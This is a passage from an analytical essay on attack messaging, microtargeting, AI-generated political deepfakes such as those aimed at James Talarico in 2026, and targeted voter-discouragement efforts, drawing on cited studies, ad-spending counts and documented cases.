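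The main risk is that the attack becomes public. Someone who reads about it in the local paper as a nasty secret text may think worse of the sender without thinking any worse of the opponent. If 1.5 per cent of the people who dislike attacks react this way, the story wipes out the gain of 300 votes once it reaches 20,000 of them.

Votta (2023), in *Unveiling the Black Box*, gives much the same reasons for expecting campaigns to microtarget their rudest messages. Campaigns can leave out people who are likely to be offended, and fewer people will react badly if they guess wrong. He cites research finding that uncivil attacks did the most damage to those attacked among people who scored high on psychopathy, a trait that involves callousness and a lack of empathy. Campaigns are unlikely to have good data on who has this trait.

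A campaign could instead target its attacks by party loyalty, because people probably mind an attack less when it is aimed at the other side. But few of its loyal supporters would have voted for the opponent anyway, so the attacks can't take many votes away. Attacks sent to supporters make more sense as a way to raise money or turnout. Lau and colleagues found some signs that negative campaigns bring partisans to the polls and discourage independents from voting, but only nine studies addressed this and the difference could be due to chance.

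Cheap production may also encourage attacks. A campaign that can afford only one television commercial has to pick an attack that will offend few viewers. With a language model, it can write a separate attack for each voter concern in its database, and by the 2026 midterms campaigns were already using AI to make attack advertisements. If some attacks work and others backfire, a campaign that tests a hundred has a better chance of finding one that works. It has to measure opinions of both candidates, though, or it will miss any backlash against its own.

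Whether language models are better at attacking than at praising is a separate question. The large experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues are a poor guide to this because they mostly tested arguments about policies. A direct test would have the same model write an attack and a positive message for the same race, then compare their effects on both candidates. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found disapproval of AI, so a campaign that openly used a chatbot to attack someone might face a backlash for both the attack and the use of a chatbot.

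Campaigns can avoid some of the backlash by leaving the attacks to outside groups such as political action committees (PACs), which raise and spend money on elections but can't be voted out. The Institute for Democracy, Journalism & Citizenship's *Final 2024 Report* (2024), from Syracuse University, found that outside organisations spent about $9.6 million on negative Facebook and Instagram advertisements that mentioned Trump and $9.3 million on those that mentioned Harris. Their advertisements became much more negative in the last two weeks of the campaign.

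Trump's own advertisements on these platforms were less negative in the final two months than earlier in the campaign, and less negative than Harris's. In those two months, groups backed by Elon Musk spent more than $6 million there on heavily negative advertisements against Harris. Outside groups may have done the attacking so that Trump didn't have to. It could also be a coincidence, since Trump used the platforms mostly to find donors and get supporters to vote.

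Finally, platforms may reward attacks. *Patterns of Negative Campaigning during the 2019 European Election* covers 8,153 Facebook posts by parties in twelve countries. Parties wrote fewer negative posts than positive or neutral ones, but people shared the negative posts more. A campaign that judges its messages by shares or clicks will tend to produce more attacks. The platform's auction may also encourage them, because it favours advertisements likely to get a response. But someone who shares an attack on a candidate has probably already decided not to vote for him, so the campaign may be choosing the messages that most please its own side.

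### Online advertising and television

Online political advertising in the United States has mostly been less negative than television advertising, although campaigns can target it narrowly. We might expect the reverse if the incentives described above were strong. *Political Advertising Online and Offline* (Fowler, Franz and colleagues, 2020) compared the Facebook and television advertisements of candidates for federal and state office in 2018. Candidates who used both were less negative on Facebook. Because this compares the same candidate's advertisements in both media, the difference can't come from less negative candidates preferring Facebook.

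However, this difference could come from the purpose and timing of the advertisements. Television commercials almost always try to persuade. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Campaigns’ Facebook Ad Use Depends on Timing, Goals* reports that only 35 per cent of Facebook advertisements from 24 Senate candidates in 2018 aimed mainly at persuasion, while 31 per cent collected contact details or other information, for example through petitions, and 21 per cent asked for money. The candidates also became more negative as Election Day approached, and Fowler and colleagues found that Facebook advertising ran earlier in the campaign than television advertising. Facebook might therefore look milder even if candidates attacked just as often on both platforms when they tried to persuade people late in a race.

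YouTube is a better comparison because nearly all its political advertisements are meant to persuade. *Platform Convergence or Divergence?* (Ridout, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) studied 145,914 advertisements by 196 congressional candidates in the last two months of the 2020 campaign. On a scale from 1 (positive) to 3 (negative), advertisements averaged 1.40 on YouTube, 1.35 on both Facebook and Instagram, and 1.25 in Google's search results. Only the search advertisements clearly differed from the rest. In 2020 Google gave political advertisers fewer ways to target people than Facebook did, so these figures do not indicate that more precise targeting goes with more attacks.

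The most recent detailed figures are from the 2024 election. *Election Advertising on Meta, Google, and Snapchat in 2024* (Fowler, Floyd and colleagues, 2025) divides candidates' advertisements into those that mention only the sponsor, only the opponent (attacks), or both (contrasts). The table covers the final two months. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, and Google's video advertisements appear mainly on YouTube.

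| Race and type of advertisement | Meta | Google video | Television |
|---|---|---|---|
| President: attacks | 7.1% | 1.9% | 25.5% |
| President: attacks and contrasts | 46.4% | 71.8% | 82.1% |
| Senate: attacks | 7.3% | 6.7% | 28.4% |
| Senate: attacks and contrasts | 55.5% | 57.2% | 54.0% |
| Competitive House races: attacks | 12.8% | 2.2% | 18.5% |
| Competitive House races: attacks and contrasts | 34.4% | 44.9% | 46.6% |

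Pure attacks were much rarer online than on television in all three kinds of race. But if we count every advertisement that mentions the opponent, the gap is smaller for the House and disappears for the Senate. A contrast advertisement can be as harsh as an attack, since a candidate may spend 25 seconds on her opponent's failings and five on her own plans. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the online figures are shares of spending and the television figures are shares of airings.

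Both of these studies classify an advertisement by whom it mentions or shows, a method that Geer also used. This keeps the results consistent, because nobody has to judge how nasty a message is, but it also counts some critical advertisements as positive. Ridout and colleagues point out that an advertisement complaining about rising crime and corrupt government counts as positive if it doesn't mention another candidate, and so does one attacking "the Democrats" or "the Republicans". The Wesleyan Media Project reports that the presidential campaigns' Facebook advertisements in 2020 often criticised the other party, so this method may make Facebook advertising look more positive than it is.

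Future Coalition PAC's advertisements show that targeted messages are hard to classify, because an attack can rely on the recipient's own views instead of harsh language. The ones telling Muslim voters in Michigan that Harris supported Israel would look like praise to a reader who supports Israel. The Syracuse researchers classed only about half of the group's spending as negative, although all of it seems to have been meant to lose her votes.

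The 2024 figures also exclude outside groups, which is a serious omission if those groups make many of the attacks. Above all, the figures compare channels rather than audiences. A Facebook advertisement can go to every adult in Pennsylvania or to a few hundred nurses, and the averages combine both.

### Narrow and broad audiences

A few studies have directly compared messages aimed at narrow and broad audiences. *Are microtargeted campaign messages more negative and diverse?* (López Ortega, 2022) examined 4,091 political advertisements on Facebook from national elections in Germany and Austria in 2017 and in Italy and Sweden in 2018. Most advertisements were positive, whether microtargeted or not. The microtargeted ones were slightly more positive, though the difference could be due to chance. López Ortega had expected them to be more negative, because opponents and journalists would be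 less likely to notice them.

This is evidence against a large effect in those elections, but the test had several weaknesses. The advertisements came from newspaper readers and other volunteers who had installed a browser plug-in, so they weren't a representative sample. López Ortega counted an advertisement as microtargeted if the sender had used even one criterion, such as age or region, a definition that includes some very large audiences. Except in Sweden, only a minority of advertisements met even that standard. The campaigns may also have been too new to microtargeting to know how to hide their attacks.

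He measured negativity by counting positive and negative words rather than attacks. "My opponent voted against safe, clean and affordable hospitals" might score as positive because it contains several positive words. The text about the clinic might also score as fairly neutral.

López Ortega mentions two earlier studies that suggest the opposite. One found that, in the 2004 and 2008 presidential campaigns, videos made only for the web contained more attacks than those that also ran on television. The other found that, in 2017, British parties mentioned their opponents more in Facebook advertisements than in their mass publicity. But both studies compare channels, so they have the same weakness as the American research.

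Votta's study comes closest to testing very narrow targeting. It covers about 912,000 advertisements on Facebook and Instagram from the three months before the 2020 American election. Votta used Google's Perspective tool to score the text of each advertisement for toxicity, meaning the kind of rude or disrespectful language that makes people leave a discussion. The study then compared these scores with Facebook's estimate of how many people each advertisement could reach, which ranged from 100 to more than a million.

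Official campaigns were more toxic when they addressed smaller audiences, which fits the theory that they hide their rudest messages from people who would object. The results for outside groups were mixed, but these groups were more likely to send toxic advertisements to broad audiences. That also fits the theory, since outside groups have less of a reputation to protect.

Another version of this research reports the opposite. In its abstract in the University of Amsterdam's repository, *Going Micro to Go Negative?* (2023) reports that narrowly targeted advertisements were less likely to be uncivil, contrary to what the researchers expected, and that outside groups were more uncivil than campaigns. This abstract may describe an earlier draft, because it mentions a simpler statistical method than the one Votta presented. The newer method accounts for which page placed each advertisement, which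 could reverse the result if, for example, small local campaigns are polite and have small audiences, while each large campaign shows its rudest messages to its narrowest audiences.

The later analysis is probably better, but a result that changes direction with the method is not very reliable. Toxicity is only one kind of negativity. The message about the clinic is polite, so Perspective would presumably give it a low score, even though it is a misleading attack.

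Public advertising archives leave out texts and chatbot conversations, so even a perfect measure of tone applied to the archives would miss many of the messages that matter most. If campaigns attack more when they expect not to be caught, they have more reason to do it in these messages. Researchers could study the texts much the way the European advertisements were studied, by asking volunteers to forward every political message they receive. They could then check whether messages that reached only a few volunteers were more negative than those that reached nearly all of them.

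## Deepfakes in campaign messages

Some attacks are easy to study because their sponsors want everyone to see them. During the 2026 midterms, Americans could watch AI-generated videos that falsely showed a Senate candidate singing in a dress, preaching in the street and scribbling in a Bible.

Many experts had expected campaigns to use deepfakes in 2024, when voters in New Hampshire got a robocall in a fake Joe Biden voice, but most campaigns held back. *AI ads skewed Talarico’s words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) cites a November 2025 study that found campaigns were wary of how journalists and the public would react. A few months later, many campaigns seemed less worried.

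### Counting AI-made advertisements

The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks American political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-made advertisements in the 2024 campaigns. For the 2026 elections, it had found almost $20 million by late May (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026). Its count rose to at least $80 million in September (*At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026) and at least $137 million in October (Greenwood, 2026). Deck (2026), the source for the last row of the table, reports that campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms.

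| Count | Advertisements | Spending | Republican share of ads | Democratic share of ads | Ads with no AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 18% | 52% |
| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% | 11% | 69% |
| To 11 October | 220 | $137 million | 81% | 12% | 73% |
| After the election | – | $187 million | 90% | – | – |

Each party's share includes groups that support it. The 90 per cent in the last row is surprising, because sponsors would have had to release about 200 more advertisements, all of them Republican, in the last three weeks of the campaign to raise the Republican share from 81 per cent. The figure may be a share of spending, which was already 88 per cent Republican in October, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026).

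Travis Ridout, one of the project's directors, told Rogelberg that Republican voters are more likely to accept AI-made advertisements because Donald Trump and other party leaders have backed the AI industry. Democrats used such advertisements too. In New York City's mayoral election, one showed Andrew Cuomo, a Democrat running as an independent, as a subway conductor and a window washer.

The totals are almost certainly too low. Wesleyan's researchers count an advertisement if it carries an AI disclaimer, if news outlets or the tracking company AdImpact have identified it as using AI, or if their own staff notice and confirm the use of AI. This method catches obvious deepfakes, such as one from Maine in which Barack Obama pats a Republican candidate on the back, but it can easily miss an AI-generated street scene or voice-over that seems ordinary. No federal law requires campaigns to label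 either kind.

The share with no disclaimer is probably also an underestimate, since labelled advertisements are easier to find. The platforms' public archives are little help. CSMaP's *When it Comes to Understanding AI’s Impact on Elections* describes how researchers at New York University checked Meta's and Google's political advertisements one by one for a small grey line reading "digitally created", because the data they could export left out the AI labels.

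In other ways, the figures make AI seem more important than it was. The rise from 33 advertisements to 164 exaggerates the growth, because Wesleyan's staff had only just begun to check advertisements themselves in May. The totals also include all the money sponsors spent on showing any advertisement with some AI in it, even if AI supplied only a stock shot of a handshake. Many of these advertisements are not deepfakes, such as one from New York's race for governor that shows the Tooth Fairy running short of cash. The $19.7 million in the May count was only about 1 per cent of the almost $2 billion that advertisers had spent on races for Congress and governor.

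The figures also provide little evidence about personalisation. Sponsors in the October count spent an average of about $620,000 per advertisement across broadcast television, internet-connected television and other digital channels. A campaign that tailored its attacks to each voter's worries would run hundreds or thousands of versions and spend little on each. These sponsors mostly made one video and showed it to everyone they could reach. The midterms are therefore much better evidence that fabrication has become cheap than that campaigns have learned to personalise it.

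### The fake James Talarico

The best-known target was James Talarico, a Democratic state representative in Texas who had been a teacher and a seminary student. He was running for the Senate against Ken Paxton, the state's Republican attorney general.

Candidates in both parties' primaries had already used AI. Paxton ran an obviously fabricated 40-second clip of his Republican rival, Senator John Cornyn, dancing with the Democrat Jasmine Crockett, as Deseret News (2026) describes. Crockett used AI to enlarge the crowd in one of her own advertisements, according to Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026).

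On 11 March the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the party's Senate campaign arm, released a video of an AI-generated James Talarico reading out his old social media posts. The Washington Examiner's *Senate GOP uses James Talarico’s words against him with deepfake attack ad* (2026) calls it the latest in a series of such videos about Democrats. The posts were real, but Talarico had never filmed himself reading them. The fake Talarico also commented on the posts, adding "So true. So true." after one about "radicalised white men". The Express Tribune (2026) reports that the words "AI-generated" appeared in a corner of the screen, where viewers could easily miss them.

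A source familiar with the committee's thinking told KEYT, a television station, that "these are Talarico's real words" and that the committee had only visualised them. This defence has some force, because a candidate's old posts are fair material for an attack and a voter who hears them accurately learns something true. But it doesn't cover the added comments, which the source did not address. The video also shows Talarico reading his old posts with satisfaction, which suggests that he is still proud of them.

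Small changes to real words can matter a great deal. The post in the video described *radicalised* white men as the country's greatest domestic terrorist threat. In its press release about the video, the NRSC left out "radicalised" and accused Talarico of saying this about white men in general.

Later videos moved further from what Talarico had said. Within several days in June, the conservative nonprofit Citizens for Sanity posted six AI-made advertisements mocking him. Paxton's campaign released its own video in September, during the Republican convention in Dallas and before the last 30 days of the campaign, when Texas bans political deepfakes. The table compares three scenes from these videos with Talarico's real statements, using Tuquero's fact-check and two reports on Paxton's video, *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) and Axios' *Welcome to the AI election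 where your eyes lie to you* (2026).

| Fabricated scene | Sponsor | What Talarico had said |
|---|---|---|
| Sings in a dress about "changing the gender of all your offspring" | Citizens for Sanity | That he opposes gender reassignment surgery for minors |
| Unrolls an "Everybody is welcome" mat at the border while armed men cheer | Citizens for Sanity | That the border should have a welcome mat and "a lock on the door" |
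| Defaces a Bible with a crayon and says that God created six genders | Paxton's campaign | Various things about God, Christianity and biological sex, some of which the video reworded or took out of context |

Another advertisement, from August, showed him as a doctor about to operate on a young child, according to Raw Story's *‘Jail time’ calls surge as 'insane' right-wing AI attack ad airs* (2026).

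By 22 June the Citizens for Sanity advertisements had appeared on Facebook users' screens about 1.4 million times. Presumably fewer people than that saw them, and some viewers may not have lived in Texas.

Paxton himself spent almost nothing on advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026) reports that over $112 million went on advertisements in the race between 8 and 27 September, 82.5 per cent of it from outside groups. But his Bible video got national news coverage, which spending totals don't measure, so a candidate with little money for television can still use a deepfake to get attention.

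Talarico told NBC that as a state legislator he had tried to ban such videos because they were misleading. In a clip that Raw America (2026) posted in October, he said he didn't need AI because the truth about Paxton was bad enough. He responded to the fakes mostly with advertisements that showed voters what he was really like. The Texas Tribune reports that he spent nearly $29 million, almost all of it on positive advertisements about his teaching, his grandfather and the cost of living, before his campaign put significant money into an attack on Paxton.

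Talarico won in November, becoming the first Democrat to win a statewide race in Texas since 1994 (Elliott, 2026, *Talarico Wins Texas Senate Race*).

### What the results can't tell us

The deepfakes did not necessarily fail, although NPR's post-election report was headlined *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026). After a midterm in which their party lost badly, Republican strategists told NPR that campaigns were still learning how to use AI in advertisements.

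Two other candidates targeted by deepfakes lost their primaries, but their defeats do not show that deepfakes work. Paxton's dancing video mocked Cornyn, and an advertisement in Kentucky showed a fake Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, holding hands with two left-wing Democrats. Massie's side also used AI against his challenger, who had Trump's endorsement.

Talarico's victory has several other possible explanations. Radcliffe (2026), in *James Talarico beats Ken Paxton in Texas Democratic breakthrough*, mentions Paxton's scandals, which troubled some moderate Republicans, as well as Talarico's appeal to churchgoers and the growth of the state's suburbs. Cobler (2026), in *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough*, adds a bitter Republican primary. The deepfakes might have reduced Talarico's vote without changing the result, or they might have won him sympathy.

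Comparing many races wouldn't solve the problem either. Suppose AI-made attacks gained Republicans half a point wherever the attacks ran, but the national mood lost the party five points everywhere. Republicans would lose many of the races in which they used AI, and the attacks would look useless even though they had helped. Sponsors also choose their targets, and they have more reason to attack a Democrat who might win than one who has no chance.

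A sponsor could measure the effect of its online deepfakes by withholding them from randomly chosen voters, as Acronym did with its advertisements against Trump in 2020. The effect is harder to measure on television, because a station shows the same thing to everyone in its area. Texas has only about 20 television markets, too few for an experiment to detect a small effect. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a field experiment on the midterm deepfakes, so we don't know whether they changed votes.

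### How much AI adds to an ordinary lie

Adrian Shelley of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told Tuquero that such scenes would once have required a full movie studio, and that few candidates would have gone to the trouble. He is surely right about the scene of the man singing in a dress. But the welcome-mat advertisement misleads people by leaving the lock out of the quotation, and Paxton and other critics had often done the same without AI.

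The essay *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* examined cases from 2024 elections around the world, using a database kept by the magazine *Wired*. It found that half of them weren't deceptive, and that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to imitate without AI. Video generators have improved since then, so some of those cost estimates may be out of date. Still, much of the harm in a deepfake can come from a false claim that could have been made in a text message.

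In an experiment reported in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger (2025) tested fabricated scandals about public officials on 5,750 Americans. Up to half of the participants believed the deepfake videos. But people were about as likely to believe the same kind of falsehood when it was presented as an audio recording or a written headline, and the videos didn't provoke stronger feelings about the politician.

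In a second task, participants had to tell real videos of politicians from fakes. People who knew more about politics and digital technology did best. Party loyalty strongly affected whether participants accepted the real videos as real, but had little effect on whether they caught the fakes.

The researchers made their fakes before today's video generators existed, so a current deepfake might convince more people. They also showed every participant the material. Outside an experiment, a video of a candidate defacing a Bible may spread much further than a sentence claiming that he did. If so, a deepfake's main advantage over a false headline is that more people see it, which an experiment on belief can't measure.

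A deepfake may still influence people who know it is fake. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios that viewers may still feel negatively about a politician after seeing him do something bad in a video they know is synthetic. In three experiments reported in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026), people watched a deepfake of someone admitting to wrongdoing. A warning that the video was fake reduced its influence, but some of the people who believed the warning still relied on the video when they judged the person's guilt. The people in these videos weren't politicians, and viewers who already have an opinion of a candidate may be harder to influence.

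### A deepfake for a chosen audience

The worry about combining deepfakes with microtargeting is that a sender can invent whatever would most upset a particular group and show it only to that group. In the hypothetical Philadelphia campaign, the woman who depends on a clinic might get a fake recording of the candidate promising to close it, while her neighbour gets one of him promising to cut the police.

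Tom Dobber and colleagues (2021) ran the best-known test of this idea in *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?* They made a deepfake of a leading Dutch Christian Democrat joking about the crucifixion, which they expected to offend the Christian voters his party relied on. In an online experiment with 278 participants, they compared the attitudes of people who saw the deepfake with those of a control group.

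Participants who saw the deepfake thought less of the politician, but no less of his party. Those whom a campaign would have targeted with it thought less of both. This suggests that choosing the audience can make a deepfake more damaging, though the effect appeared in a much smaller group than the researchers had expected.

The evidence is limited because an experiment with 278 people, divided evenly into two groups, can reliably detect only differences of at least about a third of a standard deviation. If a fifth of the participants belong to the target audience, the difference within that audience has to be at least about three-quarters of a standard deviation to be reliably detected, which would be very large for a political message. When a sample this small does produce a statistically significant result, it probably overstates the effect.

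Everyone in the deepfake group saw the same joke, so the experiment also tested targeting more than tailoring. In other experiments, tailored messages have rarely worked much better than a good general one. Tailoring may add little to a fabricated scandal too, because most people dislike a politician who takes bribes. There seems to be no larger test of a microtargeted deepfake, although such a deepfake now costs very little to make.

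Narrow targeting would also make a deepfake harder to correct, as it does with other attacks. Tuquero could check the welcome-mat video because Citizens for Sanity had posted it publicly.

### Whether deepfakes hurt their makers

A campaign caught faking a video should expect people to object. Greenwood cites an October 2026 survey by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants. In it, 95 per cent of likely voters said it was unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something he had never said, and 84 per cent objected to a campaign generating a voice that sounds like its own candidate.

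Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell, told Axios that Paxton had taken an unnecessary risk. She thought he would have done better to simply quote Talarico than to associate himself with a technology that both the left and the right distrust.

But disapproval doesn't necessarily lose a party votes. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Andreas Jungherr, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Alexander Wuttke, 2025) reports three studies, with over 7,600 Americans, on reactions to different campaign uses of AI. People disliked deceptive uses most and saw them as breaking the rules of fair campaigning. Yet learning that a party had used AI to deceive didn't significantly lower people's opinion of it, whether they supported the party or opposed it. It did make them more supportive of strict AI regulation.

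This seems to conflict with Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's later experiment on chatbots, in which using AI damaged the sender's reputation. The difference may be that the earlier studies covered the major parties, about which most Americans already have firm opinions, while the later one described a campaign organisation that participants had no reason to know. A little-known candidate might therefore have more to lose from a deepfake than the Republican Party, while a group like Citizens for Sanity, which doesn't run for office, has no votes to lose.

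An experiment by a researcher whom Marketplace (2024) interviewed suggested that AI labels on political advertisements may backfire on candidates. Participants tended not to suspect AI unless the label named it, as Florida's does. Most who saw a label based on Michigan's, which refers to manipulated material, assumed that someone had used ordinary video editing. A sponsor that wants to avoid disapproval of AI therefore has a reason to omit the label or choose the vaguest wording the law allows.

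Labelling a misleading scene as AI-generated also doesn't make it accurate. Solender describes an advertisement against Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, that shows him playing a board game with a card that reads "Death to America". The advertisement disclosed its use of AI on screen and aloud. Its sponsor defended it as based on El-Sayed's public statements and on records about him and his associates.

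If these videos win few votes, sponsors may have other reasons to make them. Using Spencer Pratt's campaign for mayor of Los Angeles as an example, FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* speculates that such videos are meant for online influencers who already like the candidate. The videos can attract followers and donations from across the country without winning many votes in the city. A sponsor might consider that a success, so campaigns' continued use of deepfakes is weak evidence that deepfakes persuade anyone.

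### Dismissing real evidence as fake

As people get used to deepfakes, politicians can more plausibly dismiss a genuine recording as a deepfake. Nate Persily, who studies AI and law at Stanford, told Axios that he worries more about this than about fakes fooling people. In August 2024 Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a large crowd waiting for Kamala Harris at Detroit's airport was AI-generated. Such a claim would be easier to believe after Crockett used AI to enlarge a crowd in 2026.

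Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno (2024) tested how well it works for politicians to dismiss real scandals as misinformation in *The Liar's Dividend*. In five survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, participants learned about a real scandal involving a politician. Some then read an invented response in which the politician called the story misinformation. The response might say that nobody can know what to believe any more, or urge supporters to rally against the politician's opponents.

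Both kinds of denial raised support for the politician, and they worked better than apologising or staying silent. But they helped only when participants had read about the scandal, and false denials did little good when participants had seen it on video. The denials didn't reduce general trust in the media.

The researchers ran these experiments before realistic AI video was common, so video may offer less protection now. Barari and colleagues' results also suggest that party loyalty already affects which real videos people accept. If so, a politician's supporters may need little encouragement to reject a damaging one. Ridout told Rogelberg that some voters may be tempted to stop believing anything, which would make it hard to vote based on facts.

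The evidence of what a campaign sent in a personalised message is usually text. If a recipient gives a reporter a screenshot of a promise, the candidate can call it a fake, because anyone can fake a screenshot in a minute. Thousands of viewers could confirm what they saw in a television advertisement, but a voter who had a private conversation with a chatbot may have no other witness, and only the campaign and its vendor hold the original record.

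### Cases outside the United States

Deepfakes in other countries have ranged from open publicity stunts to attempts to deceive voters in the last days of a campaign. Before Indonesia's 2024 election, the political party Golkar used AI to make a video of Suharto, the dictator who had ruled the country for three decades, endorsing its candidates. The party's deputy chairman posted the video on X. NPR (2024) reports that Suharto's son-in-law, who also had Golkar's support, won the presidency soon afterwards. Suharto had died in 2008, so few viewers can have thought the video was real, but it used his authority without his consent.

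Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of September 2023, a fake audio clip meant to deceive spread online. In it, Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with a journalist. Slovak media rules restricted campaign coverage just before the vote, which made the clip harder to rebut. The polls had been close, and Šimečka's party came second. For the same reasons that Talarico's win isn't evidence that deepfakes fail, there is no good evidence that the clip decided the election, although commentators have often said it did.

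The deepfake in Ireland's presidential election of October 2025 also appeared in the last days of the campaign. It imitated a news bulletin from RTÉ, the national broadcaster, and showed the left-wing candidate Catherine Connolly announcing that she was withdrawing. According to the bulletin, the vote would no longer go ahead. Connolly condemned the video and said she was still running, and Meta removed it from Facebook. She won with about 63 per cent of the vote.

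The Irish video could have cost Connolly votes without changing anyone's opinion of her, by convincing her supporters that there was no point in voting. A sender with a list of those supporters could have texted it to them alone on the morning of the election, when there would have been little time to correct it.

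## False and discouraging messages aimed at particular communities

A sender who wanted to tell only Connolly's supporters that she had withdrawn would need a list of them. Senders without such a list can choose people by race, language or neighbourhood, because these often predict fairly well how someone will vote. Several senders have done this in American elections. Some of their messages were lies, and others were merely discouraging, such as the claim that voting changes nothing.

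Suppose someone buys the phone numbers of 10,000 Vietnamese speakers in Philadelphia and texts them, in Vietnamese, that they could lose their place at the clinic if they vote. Perhaps 3,000 people read the text and 300 believe it, of whom 30 stay at home when they would otherwise have voted. Of targeting, reach and changed behaviour, targeting is usually the easiest to prove, because the sender's files may record it, and changed behaviour is the hardest. So when someone is accused of having "suppressed" a community's vote, there may be good evidence only that they tried.

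### What makes a community vulnerable

People who have faced attempts to stop them from voting have good reason to take a new threat seriously. The National Coalition on Black Civic Participation's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs' Joint Motion for Summary Judgment* (2022), filed in a lawsuit over robocalls to Black neighbourhoods, cites several precedents, including a 1992 settlement with the North Carolina Republican Party over allegations that it had sent thousands of postcards threatening Black voters with five years in jail for giving election officials false information. An expert witness in the lawsuit said that people with criminal records are often unsure whether they may vote, which makes such threats more effective.

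A false claim in Spanish or Vietnamese may go uncorrected for longer than one in English. Gabriel Sánchez, a political scientist at the University of New Mexico, told Capital & Main that he still saw very few resources for fighting disinformation in any language other than English. Private messaging makes correction even harder. PolitiFact's *Spanish-language misinformation often goes unchecked* describes falsehoods that spread through Latino families on WhatsApp, where encryption hides them from journalists and the company. People tend to believe these messages because they come from an aunt or a cousin.

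People unfamiliar with synthetic media are also more vulnerable to it. In the deepfake experiments by Barari and colleagues, people who knew more about digital technology were better at telling real videos from fakes.

Most of these weaknesses come from people's circumstances, and none of them shows that members of these communities are gullible. They also vary a great deal within a group. The Brennan Center's *Desinformación* notes that false portrayals of Democrats as communists can resonate especially with Spanish speakers who fled dictatorships. The same message may mean little to a Mexican American whose family has lived in Texas for four generations, although a campaign's database might list both voters as Hispanic.

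### Black voters in 2016

The Internet Research Agency (IRA) was a company in St Petersburg whose staff posed as Americans on social media. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* concludes that the IRA targeted no group of Americans more than Black Americans. Over 66 per cent of its Facebook advertisements contained a term related to race. In one, the IRA told Black readers to boycott the election, and it targeted the advertisement using Facebook's interest categories, such as "Martin Luther King, Jr." and "Malcolm X".

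Advertisements were a small part of the operation. The IRA spent about $100,000 on them over two years, less than the $150,000 that Aggarwal and colleagues cite, while its running costs were about $1.25 million a month. It relied much more on unpaid posts, including 61,500 on Facebook, 116,000 on Instagram and 10.4 million on Twitter.

Most of this material didn't mention a candidate. The staff built a following with harmless posts and then slipped in a political one. Their "Army of Jesus" page, which had over 216,000 followers, published a series of religious messages in late October 2016. On 1 November it claimed that Hillary Clinton approved of removing God from the Pledge of Allegiance, and the next day it returned to religious messages.

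Some political messages on pages for Black users described voting as pointless for them. Others encouraged them to support the Green Party's candidate, Jill Stein, instead of Clinton. These are opinions, so a fact-checker could do little about them. Young Mie Kim, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin, analysed the IRA's advertisements for discouraging messages and found no comparable effort to stop right-leaning people from voting.

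We know less about whom the IRA reached. Its "Blacktivist" page generated 11.2 million engagements, such as likes, comments and shares. But one keen follower can produce hundreds of these, and we can't tell from the total how many of the users were Black or how many reacted to a message about not voting. The IRA persuaded some Black Americans to sign petitions and teach self-defence classes, but these figures don't show whether it kept anyone from voting.

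The Trump campaign's 2016 database, which Britain's Channel 4 News obtained in 2020, covered almost 200 million Americans. Rabkin, Basnett and colleagues report in *Revealed* that an algorithm had sorted voters in 16 battleground states into eight audiences. One of these, named "Deterrence", included 3.5 million Black Americans. The campaign's chief data scientist later publicly described its members as people the campaign hoped "don't show up to vote".

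| State | Black share of the population | Black share of the "Deterrence" audience |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia | 32% | 61% |
| North Carolina | 22% | 46% |
| Wisconsin | 5.4% | 17% |

These figures don't prove that the campaign selected people by race. About nine in ten Black voters support Democrats, so a model built to identify firm Clinton supporters would pick out many of them anyway. We also can't tell from the label what the campaign did with the list. It might have sent these people discouraging advertisements, or just left them out of its mailings, as a campaign would leave out Carl to avoid reminding him to vote.

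Brad Parscale, the digital director of Trump's 2016 campaign, said he was "nearly 100 percent sure" that it had run no campaigns targeting African Americans. The Week's *Donald Trump's 2016 election campaign 'deliberately deterred black Americans from voting'* reports that a spokesman for Trump's 2020 campaign dismissed the allegations as "fake news". Parscale's denial is hard to reconcile with a Cambridge Analytica document seen by Channel 4, which said that the campaign had aimed a video at "AA", meaning African Americans, and had spent $55,000 on it in Georgia alone. The video showed Clinton referring to Black youths as "super predators".

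The video used Clinton's own words, and television stations aired it 402 times in October 2016, so it was neither fabricated nor secret. Facebook had no public archive of political advertisements at the time, so outsiders can't establish what else people in the "Deterrence" audience saw. Black turnout fell in 2016 for the first time in 20 years, but this is weak evidence that the campaign's messages worked, because 2016 was the first presidential election since 2004 without Barack Obama on the ballot.

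### Robocalls in 2020 and 2024

On 26 August 2020 two right-wing operatives, Jack Burkman and Jacob Wohl, sent a recorded message to about 85,000 phone numbers. A woman who introduced herself as Tamika Taylor, from a civil rights organisation called Project 1599, warned that voting by mail would put people's details into a public database, which police would use to track down old warrants and credit card companies would use to collect debts. She also claimed that the federal public health agency wanted the records to track people for mandatory vaccines. The calls cost $1,000, or just over a cent each.

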